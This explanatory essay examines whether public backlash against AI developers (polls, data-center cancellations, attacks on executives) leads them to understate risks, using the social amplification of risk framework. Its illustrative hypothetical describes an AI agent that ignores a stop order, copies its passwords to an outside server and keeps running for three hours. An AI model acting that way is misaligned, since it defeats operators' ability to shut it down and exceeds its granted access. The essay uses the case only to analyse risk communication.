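# How public backlash shapes what AI developers say about risks

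## How hostile is the public to AI companies, and what would count as understating a risk?

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sell access to their models and also run most of the tests of the models' abilities and failures, so much of what outsiders know about the dangers of AI comes from firms that earn money from it. The public has grown more hostile to these firms, especially in the United States. The backlash has shown up in polls, in protests and votes against new data centers, and in a firebomb attack on a chief executive's home in April 2026.

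One worry is that such hostility teaches developers to play down the risks of their products. Some observers think developers instead exaggerate risk, because a dangerous product sounds powerful. Others think developers who now sound calmer have changed their minds for good reasons, or that public anger makes companies more open because people will no longer take their word for anything. Judging between these views requires knowing roughly how hostile people are and toward what, and defining clearly what counts as understating a risk.

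The risks in dispute fall into two groups. Disruptive risk is harm to jobs, incomes, institutions or daily life that falls short of mass death or loss of human control. A well-known example is the warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’* (Angelo, 2026) lists that warning among the causes of the later backlash. Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death, or of AI systems escaping human control with very large consequences. Voters can picture a layoff or a higher electricity bill more easily than a catastrophe, which has no precedent and for which developers hold much of the evidence. A company could therefore be frank about jobs and evasive about catastrophe, or the reverse.

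The penalty for a misleading statement about these risks varies a good deal with where a developer makes it. Executives choose their own words in interviews and essays and face little legal danger. Safety reports, including the system cards that accompany new models, are developers' published accounts of a model's dangerous abilities, tests and safeguards. Companies that sell shares to the public must also list risk factors in their filings with the securities regulator. These are warnings to investors about what could hurt the business, and investors can sue over misleading ones. Much lobbying happens in private, so the public may not hear a company tell a legislator that a danger is too remote to regulate.

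### Four reasons why warnings might stop

Understating a risk means telling an audience that it is smaller than the speaker believes it to be. Suppose an executive has said in interviews for a year that AI has a 20% chance of putting a tenth of office workers out of a job within five years, and then stops giving the warning. If the executive still believes the 20% figure but now tells audiences it is 5%, that is understatement. If the executive still believes it but declines to discuss the subject, that is silence. If new hiring data has persuaded the executive that 5% is right, saying 5% is an honest revision. If the executive repeats the 20% figure whenever someone asks but spends the rest of every speech on new medicines, only the emphasis has changed.

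Honest revision, understatement, silence and a change of emphasis can all look the same to a newspaper reader, who sees only fewer warnings. They differ in candor, which is how closely what a speaker tells the public about a risk matches what the speaker believes. An executive who honestly revises a forecast from 20% to 5% remains candid, while one who understates the risk does not. Silence and a change of emphasis are harder to judge. No company can mention every risk on every occasion, and an executive who skips the subject at a product launch has deceived nobody. But a company that publishes the tests its model passed and withholds the ones it failed gives readers a false picture, even if everything it publishes is true. Such selective disclosure can mislead people as badly as a false number.

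Public statements alone can't separate these cases, because the difference lies in what the speaker believed, so outsiders have to compare the statements with other evidence. The best evidence is internal documents from the same months, such as test results, forecasts and memos to the board, but these tend to surface through lawsuits, leaks and official inquiries, often years late. The next best is what the speaker told a different audience, particularly one that can punish false statements, as investors can. Timing also helps a little. A speaker who softens a forecast after a run of new data is more likely to be revising it than responding to pressure, but the reverse is true if the forecast softens after only a bad month in the polls.

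Each of these comparisons can mislead. Lawyers who draft risk factors have good reason to list remote dangers, so when a filing sounds grimmer than a speech, the filing may overstate the risk. A memo from one worried researcher does not establish what a company of several thousand people believes. Forecasts about AI usually include "could" or "might", so a speaker can move from alarming statements to soothing ones without contradicting the earlier ones. Comparing public and private statements would also expose a developer that exaggerates risks, because its public statements would be grimmer.

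Company statements about layoffs show how hard it is to tell a change of emphasis from an understated risk. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* traced a change in such statements among companies that mostly use AI rather than build it. In 2024 the payments company Klarna advertised an AI assistant that did the work of 700 full-time agents. By August 2026, when the online marketplace Etsy cut 220 jobs, its chief executive said the cuts "weren't driven by AI" but added that AI was changing the skills the company needed. An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company had looked for a way to acknowledge both points, so the change of emphasis was deliberate. Whether the statement also understated anything depends on how managers picked those 220 jobs, which can't be determined from a press statement. Companies face pressure over the wording from investors, who want proof that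 spending on AI pays off, and from employees, who don't want to hear that their managers are thinking of replacing them.

### What the polls measure

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest round surveyed 3,488 adults between June 22 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the full series. The share who felt more concerned than excited was as follows.

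| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 59% |

Almost all of the overall rise came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. Since then the figure for all adults has hardly moved, but among adults under 30 it rose 16 points in two years and passed half for the first time in 2026. Worry about work also grew. McClain and Park reported that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and among those under 30 the share rose from 61% to 73%. If developers changed their tone in 2025 or 2026, a general surge of worry in those years is a doubtful cause, because overall concern on Pew's main question barely changed.

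Other pollsters did record a surge in negative views of AI. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone between March 19 and 23, 2026, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Its report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Eleven months earlier, those figures were 44% and 38%. The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same period. According to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, negative views of AI in YouGov's polling rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years.

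Wording probably explains part of the disagreement. Pew offers a middle answer, "equally", and more than a third of respondents choose it. Quinnipiac's question names only harm and good, so people with mixed feelings have to pick one or decline to answer. Over those eleven months, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. The 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup suggests the same effect. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reported that 39% of its respondents saw more harm than good and 9% saw more good than harm, which leaves about half who chose neither. Many people seem to be undecided, and they lean toward harm when a question offers no middle answer.

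The other national polls also lean negative, to varying degrees. An NBC News poll in the spring of 2026 found that 26% of voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one, as Angelo reported. In May, an Economist/YouGov poll found that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, and that pessimists about its effect on society outnumbered optimists by 51% to 25%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). By October, the Associated Press and the research center NORC found that 64% said "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The lower number does not show that opinion had softened, because the pollsters and samples were different. Young people again stand out in Gallup's work, with only 18% of those aged 14 to 29 saying they felt hopeful about AI,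 a figure that Axios cited after a crowd booed a graduation speaker for praising the technology.

This evidence does not show that the public rejects AI outright. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*. Nearly half rated AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% said the same about the risk to themselves, and 61% at least somewhat supported research that involves AI. Republicans and Democrats rated the risk almost identically. Quinnipiac found a similar gap between expectations for society and for oneself, with 70% of adults expecting fewer job opportunities and 30% of those in work very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

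### Distrust of the companies

Distrust of the companies that sell AI affects how developers talk more directly than dislike of the technology does. If people feared AI but trusted its developers, they would believe reassuring statements, and developers would benefit from making them. But a public that distrusts developers may discount whatever they say, and may take even an honest revision as spin.

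The best recent attempt to separate opinion of AI from opinion of technology leaders is a survey of Americans conducted between October 1 and 5, 2026, by Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned polling project. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably. A month earlier the figures were 42% and 51%, so a single poll can quickly go out of date. Technology leaders did worse than AI itself. Elon Musk was viewed favorably by 36% and unfavorably by 56%, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg by 27% and 53%. Most respondents didn't know the heads of the two most prominent specialist developers. For OpenAI's Sam Altman, 65% were unfamiliar with him, 22% viewed him unfavorably and 13% favorably. For Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the figures were 83%, 12% and 6%. Much of the personal hostility is therefore directed at men who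 were famous before they sold AI. Most of the public has yet to form an opinion of Altman and Amodei, so they have more to lose from a badly received remark.

Survey respondents also express distrust, though few of the questions about trust single out AI developers. Will Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, wrote that most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's best interests. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 31% did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly. Of Quinnipiac University's respondents, 76% thought that businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. That share had barely changed since April 2025, while the share expecting harm had risen by 11 points. Distrust over transparency was high before opinion of AI worsened in 2025 and 2026, and it extends to banks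 and retailers as well as the companies that build the models. In February 2026, 58% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI itself not much or not at all.

Opinion outside the United States is often more favorable. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, noted that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew had surveyed. Axios cited Stanford figures showing that the share of people worldwide who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Europe is a partial exception. Surveys in both Europe and America found more wariness than enthusiasm, and a distrust that extended to technology executives, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026). The big American developers sell worldwide, but the voters and officials who can do most to hinder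 them live in the United States, where opinion is among the least favorable.

Hostility can only change what executives say if they notice it, and for a while some did not. When Axios reporters raised the subject with executives at several leading developers, the executives were surprised to hear how negative opinion was. They considered AI as inevitable as the internet. Poll numbers were already poor in 2023, but they may not have mattered inside the companies until more tangible trouble arrived, which is a reason for caution about dating any effect of the backlash too early.

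### Data centers

Public hostility affects AI developers most tangibly through data centers, the warehouses of computers where they train and run their models. Developers need new ones to serve more customers or train larger systems. Building them requires permits from local governments, so a few hundred angry residents can obstruct a company even when a national majority cannot.

Opposition to local data centers grew very fast in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed largely the same panel in February and March and again in June and July. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%, far outside the margin of error. The share who expected AI to affect the country negatively went from 42% to just under 40%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Because 1,241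 people answered both times, a different mix of respondents cannot explain why opposition to data centers rose while views of AI did not worsen. Other surveys found similar levels of local opposition, with 65% in Quinnipiac's March poll and seven in ten in a June poll by Heatmap Pro, the data service of the energy news site Heatmap, which Fortune (2026) reported.

Quinnipiac also gave opponents three possible reasons and let them choose as many as applied. Electricity costs were chosen by 72%, water use by 64% and noise by 41%. The list did not include job losses or dangerous AI, so the poll doesn't show how many opponents had those in mind. Still, the results suggest a limit to the argument about backlash and candor. Playing down the chance of catastrophe would not reassure people worried about their power bills. To win them over, a developer would have to talk about electricity rates and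 water use, so any temptation to understate risks would start with those.

Several organizations count the data center projects that opponents have stopped, and their totals differ. The largest comes from Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), which drew on a continuous survey of public officials, regulatory filings and local media. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) summarized a smaller count kept by the climate company Relae. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, counts delayed projects as well as defeated ones. Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported its quarterly results.

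| Count | Period in 2026 | What it includes | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | January to September | Canceled after sustained local opposition | No figure | At least $260 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September | Canceled after sustained local opposition | No figure | About $130 billion |
| Relae, in McLaren | July to September | Stopped by community opposition | 16 | $64 billion |
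| Data Center Watch, in Ars Technica | January to March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |

For the third quarter, Heatmap's total is about twice Relae's. Heatmap considers even its own figure an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned spending. The upward trend is clearer than the totals. Relae counted 7 stopped projects in the third quarter of 2025 and 16 a year later, and Heatmap's dollar total for the third quarter of 2026 alone exceeded its total for all of 2025. However, the rise has not been steady, as Data Center Watch recorded a drop from the first quarter to the second.

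These sums overstate the harm to developers in one respect, because the backers of a canceled project may build it elsewhere. Local votes are not always binding, either. Fortune (2026) reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and construction began weeks later. But the obstacles have become more formal. Of the 16 projects in Relae's count, local governments stopped seven by denying permission and four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. By September, some states and cities had begun to impose moratoriums before anyone had proposed a project, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

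### Investors, politicians and violence

Financial analysts noticed the cancellations. In notes that Axios obtained, Morgan Stanley told clients that public pushback was becoming "a binding constraint", and the investment bank Jefferies wrote that data center setbacks were "sapping confidence" among investors. The worry has not yet cost the industry much money. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* reports that investors were still pouring funds into AI companies.

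That article also quoted a warning from the prospectus of SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026. The company told investors that if people came to see AI technologies as "significantly disruptive to society", governments might restrict or prohibit their use, unrest might follow, and its business could suffer. The warning is about public perception and doesn't estimate how disruptive the technology will be. It mainly shows that the company's lawyers regard public hostility as a material threat, and offers little evidence that SpaceX admits to investors what it denies to the public.

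Politicians have responded to the same mood. McLaren described the November 2026 midterm elections as dominated by data center ballot measures, and some leading House Democrats urged a national moratorium on new data centers that month. Public support for regulation extends beyond data centers. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 74% in Quinnipiac's March survey. Navigator found that 32% trusted Democrats more on AI, 23% trusted President Trump and the Republicans more, and 44% trusted neither or were unsure. Developers therefore have to prepare for attacks from both parties, either of which could use what developers admit about risk against them.

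Violence has been rare but serious. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Investigators found a manifesto that warned of human extinction through AI and called for killing AI executives and investors. Angelo described approving comments about the attack on Instagram and TikTok, including a demand to free the suspect. Shortly before that attack, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center in his district. The attacker left a "no data centers" sign at the door.

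Threats also reached the developers' offices. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) described a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee on April 15 and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed". The episode ended without violence or an arrest. San Francisco police responded to several other threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. By October, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had published *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), on the record of anti-AI violence and how new terrorist causes emerge.

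The manifesto in one attack was about extinction and the sign in Indiana was about a building, but both attacks make being visible personally riskier for executives. Ellis and colleagues reported that technology executives were reconsidering their security and how they talk about their products. This is direct evidence that hostility is affecting the people who decide what companies say, but it doesn't show how their statements will change.

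In an interview that Angelo reported a week after the attack on Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that the industry needed to do much better at explaining how the technology would benefit families and society. Those remarks alone call for a change of emphasis. But Lehane also argued that extreme predictions had failed to come true, which is a reason to revise the forecasts themselves. There was some evidence for this. In a National Bureau of Economic Research study of 6,000 executives, the vast majority had seen little impact from AI on their operations, and American unemployment stood at 4.3% in March. This evidence doesn't show whether warnings had stirred up the hostility. Calling Lehane's remarks an understatement would require evidence that OpenAI's own forecasts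 for jobs that April were worse than the picture he wanted the industry to present.

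## How do societies amplify or play down a risk?

Public alarm about a hazard often bears little relation to the harm experts expect from it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain this mismatch by proposing that most people learn of a hazard through a chain of messages, and that everyone who passes a message on can strengthen or weaken it. Researchers have mostly used this framework to study public fear of things like nuclear power, chemicals and disease. It also applies to the companies that create a hazard, because they too receive messages about it, interpret them and decide what to tell others.

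### From an event to its ripple effects

The process starts with an event, such as an accident or the discovery of a leak. Suppose a water utility uses a developer's AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to schedule repairs. One night engineers order the agent to stop, but it copies its passwords to an outside server and keeps issuing work orders for three hours, until someone cuts its connection. The water stays clean, nobody falls ill, and fixing the problems costs $40,000.

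As news of the event spreads, messages about it can carry facts, inferences, value judgments and symbols. It is a fact that the agent ran for three hours after the order to stop. The claim that it was trying to avoid shutdown is an inference, and a cartoon of a robot straddling a reservoir is a symbol. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols was the most powerful single way to change a message's effect.

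Each person or organization that handles the message is a station. Stations include the scientists who assess a risk, the institutions that manage it, news media, activists, public agencies, and friends and colleagues. A station can change the message both when it takes it in and when it composes a version for the next audience. Here, the developer's investigators write forty pages about the incident. A manager condenses them to two and changes "evaded shutdown" to "did not register the stop command". The utility's press office announces a software fault. One of the engineers tells her brother what she saw, he tells a reporter, and by the weekend the headline is that an AI refused to switch off.

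How much a risk alarms people depends partly on how much coverage it gets, how far people dispute the facts, how dramatic the reports are, and what their wording brings to mind. Heavy coverage can raise concern even when the reports are accurate. If two computer scientists argue on television about whether an AI agent meant to escape, viewers may conclude that nobody understands these systems.

People then interpret the event. Few have the time or knowledge to study it, so they rely on mental shortcuts, their own values and the views of groups they belong to. They also consider what the event implies about future dangers, and some attach a lasting stigma to a place or product. In the water agent case, a union that already opposes automation treats the incident as proof that it was right, and a candidate for mayor prints the robot cartoon on a leaflet.

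People act on how they interpret an event. Residents demand an end to the contract, two other cities suspend theirs, and a state legislator drafts a bill. Consequences beyond the direct harm are called ripple effects, and they can reach people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than a quarter. Other developers could likewise lose utility customers even if their own agents stop on command.

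The effects of a controversy can also spread from one technology to another. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes workshops in Britain on new methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Participants doubted official assurances about these methods because of the controversy over fracking for gas, recalling that "they told us it was safe".

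Finally, these responses affect the hazard itself. Utilities that restrict what their agents can do make a repeat less likely, but those that remove the agents overnight and return to paper schedules nobody has used for two years may make a burst main more likely. Similarly, after the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest stages of operation.

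### How a risk goes unnoticed

Suppose the same developer also makes an app that reminds people to take their medicine. Because of a flaw in the model, the app tells a few hundred elderly users the wrong interval between doses, and over a year sixty of them end up in hospital. That is far more harm than the water agent did. But the patients arrive at forty different hospitals on different dates, so there is no single event to report. Doctors record dosing errors, families suspect a failing memory, and the developer's support staff file the complaints under "user confusion". The problem goes unnoticed even though nobody lies about it. Because there is no protest and no new rule, more clinics recommend the app, which puts more people at risk.

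This weakening of a signal is called attenuation. The 1988 examples were radon gas in homes, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and the carcinogenic aflatoxins in peanut butter. People need attenuation because nobody could get through a day while attending to every danger in it. It does harm when it keeps people from getting protection they need. Research on the American opioid crisis, which Kasperson and colleagues summarized in 2022, found that the public response stayed muted before 2011 while the warning signs grew, which allowed the crisis to become a national emergency. After 2011, the public increasingly looked for someone to hold accountable. The same research concluded that the framework paid too little attention to economic incentives. That is a serious gap for anyone applying the framework to companies, which often gain when a warning fades.

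Attenuation can begin inside an agency, before anyone outside it has heard of the hazard. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency knew that leaded gasoline also released significant amounts of the chemical into the air, but it concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was intensely worried about contamination there. As a result, politicians, reporters and the public heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water but not from the air.

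Public concern had strengthened one signal and weakened another within a single risk assessment. Similarly, a developer under attack over children's use of chatbots could test thoroughly for harm to children and put little effort into dangers that nobody is asking about.

### What makes a signal strong

The amount of harm is a poor guide to whether people will amplify or overlook a risk. Technical analysts usually multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. By that measure, a product that kills ten people every year is equivalent to one with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000, but most people do not see the two as equal. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who co-wrote the 1988 paper, found that two broad factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explain much of how people judge hazards. People feel the most dread about hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary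 and able to kill many people at once. The most unfamiliar hazards are new, hard to observe and poorly understood.

These qualities help determine an event's signal value, or how much it suggests about future dangers. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great concern if it suggests the operators aren't in control. The water agent has high signal value for the same reason, while the reminder app has very little.

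Some events with high signal value involve no physical harm. Kasperson and colleagues suggested that when officials resign on grounds of conscience, people infer that managers are concealing the risks. When regulators announce that a contaminant poses very little risk compared with other dangers, the announcement can alarm people even if it is true, because they may infer that the regulators don't care about the victims.

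*Social amplification of risk: the media and public response* tested some of these ideas on a database of 128 hazard events. It found that amplification substantially shaped the events' social and economic impacts. Amplification also varied systematically with the characteristics of the risk, so it did not depend only on what the press chose to cover.

Trust affects how people receive all of these signals. In 1993 Slovic reported, from research on nuclear energy, that bad news lowered people's trust much more than good news raised it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. In two surveys reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), both the type of news and people's initial trust in the nuclear or food industry made a difference.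 People who already distrust AI companies have little trust left to lose, so the asymmetry may be weaker for developers than it was for more respected institutions.

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, summarized much of this as risk = hazard + outrage. Hazard is the expected harm, and outrage is everything else that makes people angry or afraid. The plus sign isn't literal, since outrage has no units. His *Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (1991) lists pairs of qualities that make a risk feel safe or dangerous, such as voluntary or coerced, familiar or exotic, and chronic or catastrophic. The water agent falls on the dangerous side of nearly all of them. Residents didn't choose it and can't control it, and a machine that won't stop is memorable and frightening. By contrast, users of the reminder app installed it themselves, and missed pills are a familiar risk. Two of the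 pairs, whether the sources are trustworthy and whether the process is responsive, depend on how the company behaves.

Sandman (1991), in *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage*, also argued that outraged people pay little attention to data about the hazard, and that companies usually can't reduce outrage much until they change their own organizations. These are a consultant's maxims, not experimental results. If they are right, shading risk estimates won't calm an angry public, though a developer might still try it.

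### Amplified compared with what?

The sociologist Arie Rip asked in 1988 whether anyone should counteract the social amplification of risk. Calling a reaction amplified sounds like calling it excessive, and an official who thinks it is will try to calm people down. But judging a reaction excessive requires some idea of how worried people ought to be. The James Hutton Institute's essay *It was like the Titanic* argues that the social amplification framework provides no such benchmark. Counting mentions of a disease on social media, for instance, can't show how many would be too many.

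"The Social Amplification of Risk" (1988) gives a partial answer. It denies that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, and it says amplification can correct technical assessments that leave out real losses, such as lost confidence in institutions. Yet it introduces its subject as the puzzle of why the public reacts strongly to risks that experts consider minor, which in practice makes expert opinion the benchmark. That benchmark works tolerably well for radon, where there is plenty of evidence about deaths, but badly for an AI catastrophe, which has no precedent and about which experts disagree widely.

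Fortunately, judging a developer's candor doesn't require a true value for the risk, because the comparison is with what the developer believes.

Another critic, Steve Rayner, complained in 1988 that the framework muddled its metaphors. Amplification suggests that a risk gets more attention, while ripples in a pond suggest that it does more damage. Attention and damage don't always go together. The James Hutton Institute essay gives the example of Grenfell Tower, the London apartment block that burned in 2017. Few people had paid attention to the danger there, but that didn't make the building less risky. The simplest fix is to use "amplification" and "attenuation" only for signals, and to ask separately what happens to the hazard.

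Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, avoided the problem of the missing benchmark by treating amplification as something people attribute to one another when they try to explain why others react differently. In everyday disputes, this attribution is often an accusation. An executive who calls critics alarmist is accusing them of amplifying a risk, and so is a critic who says that developers exaggerate the dangers of AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI made a mild version of the charge in April 2026, when he questioned whether some of the public conversation about AI was responsible. This approach is useful for studying who accuses whom, but it can't settle which of them is right, so it doesn't resolve whether to shut down the water agent.

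The sociologist William Freudenburg thought the framework had neglected the organizations that run hazardous technologies. In *Nothing Recedes Like Success*, Freudenburg (1992) argued that these organizations can make an accident more likely before any signal reaches the public. One cause is "the atrophy of vigilance". Freudenburg warned that an organization can become complacent when it manages a danger for a long time and expects few failures. Staying attentive is especially hard in jobs that consist of watching equipment that almost never fails.

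Freudenburg took care not to accuse risk assessors of conscious bias. This matters for judging developers, because a company that has lost sight of its own hazards may sincerely but wrongly tell the public that they are small. *Risk, responsibility and recreancy* (Freudenburg, 2001) uses "recreancy" for the failure of institutions to do their jobs with the vigor that public trust requires. A developer could fail in this way without understating any risk.

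In 2022, Kasperson and colleagues defended the framework but made only modest claims for it. They said it was useful for organizing evidence and exploring hypotheses, but that it was not a theory and could not predict social outcomes. They also acknowledged that the framework predates social media, where algorithms influence which messages spread and platforms can profit from misinformation. They added that few studies had considered how people amplify or attenuate benefits as well as risks. AI companies often promote both the benefits and the risks of their technology.

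### Studies of AI

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, applied the framework to South Korea. They collected 56,468 news articles that mentioned generative AI, published by 115 outlets between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected 68,393 reader comments, up to ten per article, chosen by likes minus dislikes. The articles and comments came from Naver, the country's largest news portal, which also competes in the generative AI market. They used a language model to sort the longer comments and each sentence of the articles into topics.

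Much of this material had little to do with risk. The largest topics in the articles included corporate uses of AI, robots, chipmakers and the stock market. The largest topic in the comments was the short selling of shares, followed by iPhones and Samsung's Galaxy phones. To look for risks, the researchers took 22 definitions from an earlier study of government guidelines. They converted both the definitions and the topics into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair:

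similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A score of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The highest scores were as follows.

| Rank | News articles | Reader comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Labor market (0.483) |
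| 5 | Hallucination (0.508) | Leakage of sensitive information (0.482) |

Kim and Jung concluded that the press and the public perceived different risks, and that the press had only limited influence on what readers discussed. The evidence for a difference is thin. Three of the top four risks in the articles are also the top three in the comments. Kim and Jung regarded similarity scores below 0.5 as not meaningful, and the comments' score for the labor market falls below that threshold. The scores also measure subject matter rather than alarm, so a comment that AI will never take anyone's job could score high on job losses. They acknowledged that they had no objective measure of amplification.

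The study is even weaker on catastrophic risk. None of the 22 definitions describes a catastrophe, although the one for governance mentions human control over AI. One reader compared ChatGPT to the film *Terminator* and predicted that machines would keep humans as servants. That comment was grouped under a topic the researchers had labeled "cryptocurrencies and damages".

Kim and Jung also described earlier studies of public discussion of AI. In 2020 Neri and Cozman traced how sentiment shifted over a decade of posts on X. In 2024 Schwarz examined 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI and found that those that emphasized threats to society more tended to attract more views and comments. This fits the idea that dread strengthens a signal, but the sample leaves out frightening videos that few people watched.

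### The developer as a station

These studies measured the press and the public, but a developer comes before both in the chain of communication. It creates the hazard, employs many of the people who assess it, and often writes the first account of what went wrong. Kasperson and colleagues observed that anyone who passes on a message rewrites it to fit institutional rules, the demands of their role and the interests they expect the audience to have. A developer that expects a hostile audience therefore has a reason to play down a risk before anyone else hears about it.

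*Agent-based computational modelling of social risk responses* (Busby, Onggo and Liu, 2015) simulates how beliefs about risk spread when the public and those who communicate about risks have expectations of each other. It draws on earlier findings that these communicators know the public is cynical and adjust what they say in advance. The public then corrects for the bias it expects. The simulation also separates what people privately believe from what they express, because they have reputations to protect.

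Such corrections can produce understatement even if nobody wants to deceive. Suppose the public assumes that developers halve their risk estimates, and so doubles whatever it hears. If a developer believes a risk is 10% and says so, the public will believe it is 20%. The developer has to say 5% for the public to believe 10%, and by halving its estimate it makes the public's assumption correct.

A signal can also fade inside the company. If a researcher estimates a risk at 10% and three managers in turn each cut the figure by a fifth to avoid sounding alarmist, the chief executive hears about 5%. The chief executive may then repeat that figure in good faith, and an outsider who compared the executive's speeches with their beliefs would not discover that the managers had understated the risk.

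Concern for reputation could also have the opposite effect. In the simulation by Busby and colleagues, people tend to express beliefs that are already common in public discussion. If most of the public thinks AI is dangerous, a developer that wanted to fit in would sound more worried. The argument that hostility weakens a developer's signal therefore also has to assume that admitting a danger brings the company more blame than credit, and the framework doesn't include that assumption.

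### Four predictions

If admissions bring more blame than credit, the framework suggests four things about how developers and the public will behave. These inferences go beyond the 1988 paper, which explains how signals change but doesn't forecast what a particular company will say.

Public hostility will probably lead developers to make fewer voluntary statements about the risks that people dread most. A statement about losing control of AI has a much higher signal value than one about slower hiring, so it is riskier to make to a hostile audience. As hostility grows, voluntary warnings of catastrophe should decline faster than warnings about jobs, while statements that the law requires should hold steady. The opposite pattern would count against this prediction. A decline that fits the prediction could also happen because developers honestly revised their views, in which case their private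 forecasts should have become more optimistic too.

Frank discussion is likely to move from public to restricted audiences, because a public warning passes through reporters, activists and rival companies, any of whom may strengthen it, while a confidential briefing for regulators passes through far fewer intermediaries. Private briefings would then stay detailed while the public versions get thinner. If both get thinner, the company may be hiding the risk from everyone or may have stopped looking for it, as Freudenburg feared. Companies may also keep details secret for safety, since a full account of how a model could help someone build a weapon might be dangerous. Secrecy about dangers that outsiders couldn't exploit would therefore be stronger evidence that a company is trying to avoid backlash.

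When withheld facts come out, the public should react more strongly than if the developer had announced them, because people learn about the concealment as well as the hazard. For example, if the water utility's customers learn of the runaway agent from a leaked report in which a manager has changed "evaded shutdown" to something milder, they have reason to be angry about the edit as well as the incident. Companies probably hide their worst news, which would cause more anger however it came out, so a fair test would compare similar facts that reached the public by different routes. The effect could be small among people who already expect developers to conceal things.

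New rules are likely to follow the exposure of a danger more often than a developer's warning about it. Exposure gives legislators an event that voters remember and somebody to blame, whereas acting on a company's warning means relying on a forecast from a source that many people distrust. The opioid crisis is consistent with this, since years of growing warning signs produced little public response. A major law that passed because of developers' own warnings, without a scandal or accident, would be evidence against the prediction. If the prediction is right, a developer that hides a danger can delay regulation for as long as it stays hidden, while one that discloses a danger may anger the public without getting the rules it asked for.

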